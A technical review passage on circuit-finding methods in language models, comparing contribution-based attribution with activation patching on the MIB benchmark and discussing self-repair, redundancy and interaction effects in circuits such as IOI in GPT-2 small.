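In one experiment in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a contrast prompt. They scored individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, such as "are" after "The parents". Each neuron's score was its full activation, measured from zero rather than from its activation on a contrast prompt, multiplied by the frozen-model gradient. A neuron can therefore score highly even if it has the same activation for singular and plural subjects. They still had to choose two answers to compare, such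 as "are" and "is".

### What stays fixed

All of these methods make credit add up by treating some quantities as constants, although the model computes them from the prompt.

| Method | Held constant | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Attention weights, normalisation scale | Why heads attend where they do |
| UNPACK | Attention weights and neuron activations where credit passes through them, normalisation scale | How much the attention weights or activations would change if their inputs did |
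| Attribution graphs | Attention patterns, normalisation scale, error terms | Why heads attend where they do, and what produced the errors |
| Kamath and colleagues' extension | Normalisation scale, scores at other positions when explaining one score | Why one position won the competition for attention |
| RelP | Attention weights, normalisation scale, activation gates | What happens when the attention weights or gates change |

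The effect of fixed attention is easiest to see in IOI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover head adds 10 to the logit difference for each unit of attention to "Mary" and subtracts 10 for each unit of attention to "John". If it gives 0.6 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", the logit difference is 6 − 1 = 5. Now suppose that without the S-inhibition heads it would give 0.35 to each. The logit difference would then be 0, so the answer depends entirely on the S-inhibition heads, but they don't appear in the sum 6 − 1.

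Information flow routes can still include these heads, because they write to the residual stream at the final position and may supply a large share of it. Their inclusion would not show that they influence where the name movers attend. UNPACK traces this connection through the query branch, but it always assigns that branch a third of the credit, however much the name mover's attention would shift. Measuring that shift requires an intervention.

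These methods all hold the normalisation scale fixed, so they miss another kind of influence. A component that adds a large vector to the residual stream can increase the standard deviation by which the model divides the whole state, and so weaken every other component's signal.

Tracing a single run also can't easily explain why something did not happen. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive, but an attribution graph shows only active features. Tens of millions of features are inactive, and almost all of them are irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and they expect such prompt pairs to be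 important in future circuit research.

So researchers still need contrast prompts to find out what is specific to a task or what the model suppressed. Unlike in patching, they trace each run completely before comparing the two. A component that does the same thing on both prompts therefore appears in both traces, and researchers can try another contrast without retracing the first prompt. But which components count as specific to the task still depends on the second prompt, as it did when Ferrando and Voita compared greater-than prompts whose start years ended in "01" and "00".

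## Whether a component's contribution matches its causal effect

A component's contribution and its causal effect can disagree completely. Suppose the residual stream at the final position holds only two numbers, the logits of "Mary" and "John", and three components write to it. The numbers below are invented, and the shares come from the formula for information flow routes:

| Component | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Share of the sum | Logit difference without it |
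|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| C | 2 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 1.0 |

The components' contributions sum to 12.5 for "Mary" and 11.8 for "John", so the logit difference is 0.7. Component A supplies 82% of the sum, but it raises both names' logits equally, and without it the model still prefers "Mary" by 0.7. Component B's share is zero, but without it the model answers "John".

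UNPACK would rank these three correctly because it starts from the logit difference, to which A contributes 0, B contributes 1 and C contributes −0.3. But in a real model, most components act through later ones. A method based on contributions then has to estimate how much each component supplied to an intermediate sum, and it does not test how the rest of the model would respond if that component were missing.

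A component's causal effect also depends on what researchers replace its output with, so any comparison between that effect and the component's contribution does too. The last column of the table shows the effect of zero ablation, but patching B with its output from the contrast prompt would have no effect if B wrote the same values on both prompts.

### Scoring circuits at many sizes

The broadest comparison comes from the circuit track of the MIB benchmark, in which Mueller and colleagues tested information flow routes alongside patching and its approximations. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, on IOI, two-digit arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For each method, they did the following:

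1. Score every edge in the model on a set of training prompts.
2. Use the scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.
3. Ablate everything outside each circuit with values from a fixed contrast prompt, and calculate the faithfulness f.
4. Plot f against circuit size k, and measure the area between this curve and the line f = 1.

They call this area the integrated circuit-model distance, or CMD:

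CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

A score of 0 means that the circuits match the full model at every size. A second score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so CPR rewards circuits that outperform the full model.

The CMD is 0.75 if every circuit smaller than the whole model recovers none of the behaviour. The two largest circuits contain 50% and 100% of the edges, and the latter is the whole model, so its faithfulness is always 1. The area is then 0.5 for the first half of the axis and, with a straight line between the last two points, 0.25 for the second half. Random circuits score close to 0.75, so even half of the model's edges, chosen at random, usually recover almost none of the behaviour.

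Very small circuits have little effect on CMD because they take up so little of the axis. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% onwards would still score about 0.015.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Gemma-2 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
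| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| EAP with contrast values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG with contrast values | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The EAP-IG row uses the version that averages gradients between the two inputs, which Mueller and colleagues call EAP-IG-inputs. Exact edge patching was too slow for the larger models.

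On IOI, information flow routes did clearly better than random only in GPT-2 small. On Llama-3.1 their CPR was 0.09, below the 0.25 that circuits recovering nothing would get, so their faithfulness must have been negative at some circuit sizes. At those sizes, keeping the edges they selected moved the model further from the right answer than keeping no edges.

Results were much better on arithmetic, at 0.22 against 0.75 for random. One possible reason is that the arithmetic contrast replaces both numbers, while the IOI contrast replaces only the giver's second mention with a third name. More of what the model writes should therefore differ between the two arithmetic prompts, so a method that selects large contributions is more likely to select edges that matter to the test.

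Information flow routes beat random circuits in eight of the eleven combinations of task and model, but in two of those the margin was 0.03 or less. EAP-IG did much better in every combination.

### A model with a known circuit

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which edges belong to the circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to perform IOI using a simplified circuit they had specified in advance. They could then check each method's ranking of the edges against that circuit without ablating anything.

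The ranking was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 |
| EAP with contrast values | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 |
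| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Information flow routes tied with the method that beat them by a wide margin on CMD. The random ranking should average 0.5, so its score of 0.44 suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little here. But the gap between 0.71 and 0.28 is far too large to dismiss as noise. Exact edge patching is also the only method in the table that directly measures each edge's causal effect.

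Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's poor results on this model and on Qwen-2.5. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when researchers ablate many edges together. They point out, however, that a method that learns which edges to keep, and so considers many at once, didn't perform best either.

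A shortage of examples can't easily explain the score of 0.28, because noise should pull a ranking towards 0.5, not below it. The reversed ranking would score 0.72, so the patching scores contain information about the circuit but put the edges in roughly the wrong order. Testing edges separately could cause this if circuit edges can substitute for one another, but the results don't confirm this.

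The known-circuit result shows that contributions can identify the right edges, but it may not carry over to larger models. This model has only 24 heads and learned a single task, so components outside the circuit may have added little for other purposes. In a general language model, components add large vectors for many purposes unrelated to the answer under study.

### Whether the benchmark favours patching

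CMD uses contrast values for ablation, and so do the methods that score best on it. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage, because these methods find circuits under nearly the same conditions as the test.

The two EAP rows differ only in what replaces the original values, so comparing them shows roughly how large the advantage is. On IOI in GPT-2 small, switching from contrast values to averages raised CMD from 0.03 to 0.29, most of the way to the 0.42 that information flow routes scored. On Llama-3.1, it raised CMD only from 0.01 to 0.04, while information flow routes scored 0.83. On the known circuit, where the test involved no ablation, averages did slightly better than contrast values. The choice of ablation therefore explains much of the gap in GPT-2 small but very little in Llama-3.1.

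Another disadvantage of information flow routes is that they use part of a circuit's limited number of edges on processing common to both prompts. EAP with averages does this to a lesser extent. In the test, the contrast prompt supplies nearly the same values for those edges, so including them takes up space without improving faithfulness, even if the model needs them.

Mueller and colleagues' changes to the method may also have made it worse. Their version compares a component's whole output with the whole input of each later component, whereas Ferrando and Voita's original follows each source position separately. The shares into each component still add up to 1.

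These shares aren't comparable across the model. In GPT-2 small, the final sum has 157 inputs, counting the embedding, so the average share is about 0.6%. A head in layer 1 has only 14 inputs, so the average share is about 7%. Mueller and colleagues therefore used a greedy search instead of taking the highest-scoring edges overall. The search starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into the circuit so far.

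Once this search reaches an early component, that component's inputs tend to outrank most of the remaining edges near the output, even if the component contributes almost nothing to the answer. Multiplying the shares along each path would have avoided this. The adaptation isn't the only cause, because Ferrando and Voita's own method also applies its threshold to each step separately, but the weakness does more harm when the number of edges is fixed.

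Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the same Llama-3.1 tasks, and its average CMD was 0.08, against 0.10 for EAP-IG and 0.59 for information flow routes. RelP, like information flow routes, treats attention weights and normalisation as constants, so freezing these is unlikely to be the main reason that information flow routes do badly. Unlike information flow routes, RelP measures influence on a chosen answer, and in this test it used the difference between two prompts.

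Influence on the answer may matter more than the contrast. Arora and colleagues ran an experiment that had no contrast prompt but still compared two verbs, and small circuits reached good faithfulness under both mean and zero ablation. So a method can find components with a causal effect without a contrast prompt, at least on simple grammatical sentences.

### The 2025 shared task

Later in 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran an open competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. All three worked on improving or combining estimates of causal effect.

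Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores of several methods and considered including contribution scores from information flow routes. They rescaled the other methods' scores so that the scores into each component added up to 1, then used the same greedy search as Mueller and colleagues. The results were clearly weaker than EAP-IG's, so they left the routes out. This is a second negative result, but both studies used the same adaptation, so we can't tell whether the adaptation was at fault.

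Their final method averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and from edge pruning, a slower technique that learns which edges to keep. Compared with EAP-IG alone, the combined method raised the average CPR over three combinations of model and task from 1.59 to 1.83, but left the average CMD at 0.03. CMD had almost no room for improvement on these tasks.

A second team noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on some samples of a task and negative on others. They recalculated the scores on resampled training data and removed edges whose sign was inconsistent, and their circuits were among the best on CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest that the filtering acts as regularisation by suppressing edges with strong but inconsistent effects. The changes in sign are a reminder that an edge's causal effect, which contributions are supposed to predict, varies from prompt to prompt.

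The third team measured the effects of entire paths from input to output. On IOI, their CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, similar to exact edge patching's 0.02 and 0.49. Measuring effects by direct intervention therefore doesn't guarantee a good circuit. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on which score they used.

### Knockouts in larger models

Chen and colleagues tested contributions without a contrast prompt. Before UNPACK starts its backward walk, it can score how strongly one component feeds another. For an attention head, the score is how much the earlier component's contribution to the attention score varies across positions, since adding the same amount at every position leaves the attention pattern unchanged. For an MLP block, it is the size of the earlier component's contribution to the neurons' inputs.

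They summed these scores over all later heads or all later MLP blocks, using 1,000 sentences of general text. Then they subtracted a component's output from the input to the later attention layers or to the later MLP blocks, leaving everything else unchanged. They measured how much this knockout increased perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The table gives the average rank correlation between the score and the increase in perplexity among components in the same layer.

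| Pythia model | Knockouts | Attention | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410 million | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1.4 billion | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8 billion | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9 billion | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Contribution predicts causal effect well here, and the relationship doesn't weaken with size. However, Chen and colleagues picked only about five components per layer and spread them across the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among components with similar scores. Some of the correlation may also reflect vector size alone, because a component that writes a larger vector tends to score higher and to do more damage when removed.

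The test also concerns general text, not the choice between two answers. In the example at the start of this section, removing component A would lower both names' logits by 10 and greatly disrupt the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, but wouldn't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". A component can therefore rank correctly in the knockout test and still be irrelevant to a circuit for IOI.

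Chen and colleagues also tested the credit each input token receives at the end of the backward walk. In GPT-2 small, they set token embeddings to zero one after another, either most-credited first or least-credited first, and tracked the probability of the model's predicted word. A larger area between the two probability curves means a better ranking. Over 300 sentences, the area was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for information flow routes and −0.001 for a random ranking. Information flow routes can thus identify the words a prediction depends on, even though they are poor at identifying the edges that distinguish an IOI prompt from a contrast prompt.

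### First-layer heads

The credit UNPACK assigns to components inside the model has a problem that these tests don't reveal. Its rankings agree best with the known IOI connections when Chen and colleagues leave out the first layer. The next table shows how much credit individual heads get for feeding the name movers, on IOI prompts and on matched prompts with three different names.

| Head | In the IOI circuit? | Credit on IOI prompts | Credit on three-name prompts |
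|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No | 13.26% | 13.61% |
| 0.1 | Yes, duplicate token head | 13.09% | 16.71% |
| 0.9 | No | 9.77% | 9.11% |
| 0.4 | No | 9.32% | 10.73% |
| 0.5 | No | 9.25% | 11.32% |
| 8.6 | Yes, S-inhibition head | 1.46% | 0.60% |

When no name repeats (second column), head 8.6's contribution is less than half its value in the IOI column. The first-layer heads' contributions stay about the same or grow, as expected if these heads act like a constant bias. From the IOI column alone, one would conclude that the first-layer heads matter most and that head 8.6 hardly matters.

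Wang and colleagues' results show how far this credit can be from causal effect. Heads 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 are outside their circuit but together get about 42% of the credit for feeding the name movers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the heads outside the circuit, including these four, with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. This is consistent with the four heads adding a bias, because averaging preserves any constant that a head adds, but it doesn't show that the model could perform as well without that constant.

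The way UNPACK divides credit may contribute to the problem. Suppose a head's attention score for "Mary" is 6. One component adds 5 at every position, and another adds 1 only at "Mary". The key branch gives the first component five sixths of the credit, but removing that component would not change the attention pattern. The scores in the knockout test avoid this because they measure variation between positions, whereas the backward walk processes one position at a time.

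UNPACK calculates credit without a contrast prompt, but Chen and colleagues needed one to identify the constant components. They acknowledge that the method cannot separate bias from signal when no such prompt exists.

Greater-than is an example of this. Chen and colleagues had no matched control for it, so they couldn't check whether first-layer components behave like a bias there too, and instead reported each ranking with and without the first layer. They tested four of Hanna and colleagues' claims about which components feed which, and scored each claim by the highest-ranked component in the group it names. The median ranks were between 2 and 3.5 without the first layer, but three of the four worsened to about 9 or 10 when it was included.

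Even the better ranks are modest evidence. Of the six heads that Hanna and colleagues named as feeding MLP block 8, the highest ranked second among 60 components and the lowest ranked 31st. If the order were random, the best of six would come first or second about 19% of the time. Excluding the first layer, circuit components had a median rank of 8, compared with 14 for the others, so credit carries some information about the circuit but wouldn't be enough to find it.

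Chen and colleagues conclude that measuring contribution doesn't replace intervention. They propose using the graph to find promising routes, then intervening to test them.

### Intervening on features

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses. To test one, they change a group of related features in the original model, often by multiplying their activations by −1, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

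When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit pathway but left the size pathways mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95 with high confidence. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into pathways more strongly than they support any exact account of what each pathway computes.

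Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output, counting all paths, predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edges or its activation did. Graph influence is therefore a useful guide to which interventions will have an effect, although many individual predictions will be wrong.

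A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compare the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew substantially with each further layer, and predictions of the effect's size worsened more than predictions of its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. Long paths through a graph are therefore less trustworthy than single steps, even when each step looks convincing.

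The experiments on specific prompts are also more lenient than they may appear. They usually change several features at once and test only whether the effects go in the expected direction. The reported result comes from whichever of several layer ranges gave the largest effect, which favours a positive result. The experiments also keep attention patterns fixed at their original values during the intervention, so they can't detect the effects that the graph omits because it freezes attention.

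Arora and colleagues found a group of neurons that looked important in the graph but didn't change the model's top answer when scaled. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their method selected 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Five groups changed the top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. The sixth group, for the concept of a state, left the top answer unchanged, although its neurons had passed the same threshold as the others.

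Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions asking for a state capital.

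## Redundancy and interaction between components

Noising and denoising can disagree about a component if other components can perform the same function, or if it works only in combination with others. In both cases, patching one component at a time can give misleading scores.

### OR and AND

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two logic gates. Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. A later component that computes A OR B outputs 1 when at least one of them is 1, while one that computes A AND B outputs 1 only when both are. Noising sets A to 0 in the clean run, denoising sets it to 1 in the contrast run, and each score is the resulting change in the output. For comparison, the last row of the table uses the average of A and B instead of a gate.

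| Later component computes | Clean run | Clean run with A at 0 | Noising score | Contrast run | Contrast run with A at 1 | Denoising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Inputs A and B get the same scores, so noising misses both inputs to an OR gate, and denoising misses both inputs to an AND gate. In a transformer, heads that do the same job in parallel behave like an OR gate, and a head that needs an earlier head's output behaves like an AND gate.

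*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes the omission of important mechanisms from circuits to OR gates, in which either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output. A search that removes components one at a time, and keeps only those whose removal changes the output, drops A because B is still there, and then has to keep B. The resulting circuit gives the right answer but is missing half of the mechanism, and which half depends on the order of the search. The paper proposes combining noising and denoising to distinguish OR gates, AND gates and simple addition.

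### Self-repair

In language models, OR-like behaviour often takes the form of self-repair, in which later components offset the ablation of an earlier one by changing their outputs. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are the standard example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating the three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

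Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so should favor networks with backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout is not the only cause, since they found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. They named the effect after the mythical Hydra, which grows new heads when one is cut off.

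Using 1,209 factual prompts, one study compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the drop in that logit after replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing the output also disrupts any later layers that use it.

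Two responses in later layers explained the difference. A later attention layer often added more to the answer's logit, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less once the ablated layer was no longer raising it. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. The compensation was typically incomplete, so ablation still detects such layers, but with much lower scores.

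Normalisation can also contribute to self-repair, because removing a large vector strengthens the remaining signals (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*). Normalisation doesn't account for the backup name movers, which kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed.

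### Counterweights

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components instead respond to the main signal in the same way all the time. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then moved those neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much various later neurons and directions supported the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

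support = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose of the main signal, which is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 halfway between the two statements, and −1 at the opposite statement's value. A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, so its support rises as the main signal weakens. Of the 81 later directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

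Ahmad and colleagues found that support changed steadily with the dose, whereas a component that responds only to a failure should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone and then rise sharply. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the support at one half and minus one half, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This makes a sudden switch unlikely, though it doesn't rule out every gentle curve. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

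*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found a gradual response to removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, and heads that normally suppress copying weakened until their suppression had almost disappeared. However, hiding the retrieval heads' outputs only from the later heads that read them directly did not reproduce the backup response. The backup heads must therefore also be responding to changes that reach them through other components.

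If the response is gradual, the components that compensate for an ablation should also support the answer more on ordinary prompts where the main signal happens to be weak. The amount of repair would also depend on the ablation method. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to their average, 2, gives a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. Zero ablation therefore more than reverses the signal on the true statement but strengthens support for the right answer on the false one.

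### Overdetermined causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the definition of a cause that patching relies on, which is roughly that C causes E if E would not have happened without C. In a standard counterexample from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Neither rock counts as a cause under this definition, because the bottle would have broken without it.

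This is overdetermination, which has the structure of an OR gate. Mueller classifies backup heads as a related case, preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Preemption is easier to investigate, because researchers can ablate the components they already know about and look for others that start to matter. With true overdetermination, ablating single components doesn't show which combinations to test. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 patched runs per prompt, and every set of three would take 487,344.

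Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active, for the same reason that denoising detects the inputs to an OR gate. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found true overdetermination in a large language model. Each redundant component usually contributes something, so ablating one has a measurable effect. McGrath and colleagues' results fit this, since about 30% of the loss remained. Single-component scores are therefore more likely to understate the importance of redundant components than to miss them, but an understated score can still fall below the threshold for including a component in a circuit.

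### Pure and natural indirect effects

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, generalise the difference between noising and denoising beyond simple gates. They use causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for separating the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. For any component M, there are four possible runs. Let Y(clean, contrast) be the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt but M has its output from the contrast prompt, and similarly for the other combinations. Then:

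pure indirect effect (PIE) = Y(contrast, clean) − Y(contrast, contrast)

natural indirect effect (NIE) = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, contrast)

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(contrast, clean) − Y(clean, contrast) + Y(contrast, contrast)

The PIE is the denoising score and the NIE is the noising score. When the PIE is added to the interaction, the terms Y(contrast, clean) and Y(contrast, contrast) cancel, leaving the NIE:

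NIE = PIE + interaction

The gates confirm this:

| Later component computes | PIE | Interaction | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 |

A negative interaction means that M's output matters less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a positive interaction means that it matters more.

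Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that passes only through M, and the interaction as something that noising mixes in. But the PIE also depends on the rest of the model, which stays in the contrast state. Swapping the labels "clean" and "contrast" exchanges the PIE and NIE and reverses their signs, but leaves the interaction unchanged. Each score measures M's effect with the rest of the model in one particular state, and the interaction is the amount by which that effect differs between the two states.

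### Why interaction is hard to avoid

The residual stream lets information pass around any component. When a researcher patches a head in layer 9, the stream still carries everything that earlier layers and the other heads in layer 9 wrote on the original prompt. Later layers receive the sum of the patched head's output from one prompt and everything else from another. Because attention, normalisation and MLP blocks are nonlinear, the effect of one part can depend on the other, so their separate effects may not simply add up.

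Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δMᵀ H δB

where δM is how much M's output changes between the prompts, δB is how much the bypass changes, and H is the average curvature of the later computation (its matrix of second derivatives). The interaction is zero if M or the bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers respond linearly.

As a simple example of the formula, suppose the stream holds a single number z and the later layers compute 10z + z², which has a curvature of 2. Suppose also that M and the bypass both contribute 0 on the contrast prompt. The table compares two clean prompts, one further from the contrast prompt than the other.

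| Clean prompt | M adds | Bypass adds | PIE | NIE | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further away | 2 | 3 | 24 | 36 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| Closer | 1 | 1.5 | 11 | 14 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

Halving both changes reduces the interaction to a quarter of its size, while the PIE and NIE fall by only a little more than half. Without the z² term, the interaction would be zero at any distance.

To see how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by NIE and by PIE. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that noising and denoising put the heads in the same order.

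| Task and contrast | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular or plural subject | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, year ending in "01" | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, year ending in "01" | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

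They attribute this pattern to how similar the prompts are, but similar wording is only a rough guide, because the greater-than prompts differ in just two digits. Their formula depends on how far the activations move and how much the later layers curve between them. Some of the disagreement may also come from heads that hardly matter, since tiny differences can reorder scores close to zero.

Interaction was nearly absent from most of the small test models built with Tracr, which compiles a simple program into the weights of a transformer so that researchers know exactly which components do what. In 99 of the 129 models, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its bypass rarely affect the same operation. A method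 that finds the right circuit in these models may therefore never have been tested on the interactions that occur in ordinary language models.

### Interaction in the IOI circuit

The next table shows the average scores of selected IOI heads across 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three new names in each contrast prompt. The ranks are out of all 144 heads, from the most helpful to the most harmful.

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | Interaction |
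|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
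| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the highest PIE, but noising it worsens the answer by only 0.294 because the interaction cancels most of its effect. Noising head 9.6, another name mover, improves the answer on average. A researcher who relied on noising alone could conclude that head 9.6 pushes the model away from the right name.

Denoising understates the importance of the heads that detect the repeated name. The S-inhibition, induction, duplicate token and previous token heads in the table have PIEs near zero, although all of them rank among the top seven under noising. This is because the contrast prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring one of these heads can turn the name movers' attention away from a name but can't give them "Mary" to copy. These heads affect the choice between "Mary" and "John" only when the rest of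 the model is processing those names, which makes them part of an AND structure.

These are averages, and the effects vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE was larger than its average.

A head's interaction score doesn't show which other components are involved. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised heads together and calculated a cross-interaction:

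joint effect of A and B = NIE of A + NIE of B + cross-interaction

For an OR gate this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, and for an AND gate it is 1 = 1 + 1 − 1, so the signs are the reverse of those in the gate table above. All 36 pairs that combined an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate token or previous token head had negative cross-interactions, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on the others.

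The results for the eight backup heads were less consistent. Wang and colleagues had described four of them as behaving like name movers, and all four had negative interactions, as expected of redundant heads. Yet for three of these four, ablating the name movers hardly changed the NIE. The biggest changes were in head 10.2, whose NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2, which went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Together these two account for about four fifths of the total rise across the eight heads, and so for most of the repair by this measure. Neither had behaved like a name mover in Wang and colleagues' description. Head 10.2 attended equally to both names, and head 11.2 attended more to the giver's.

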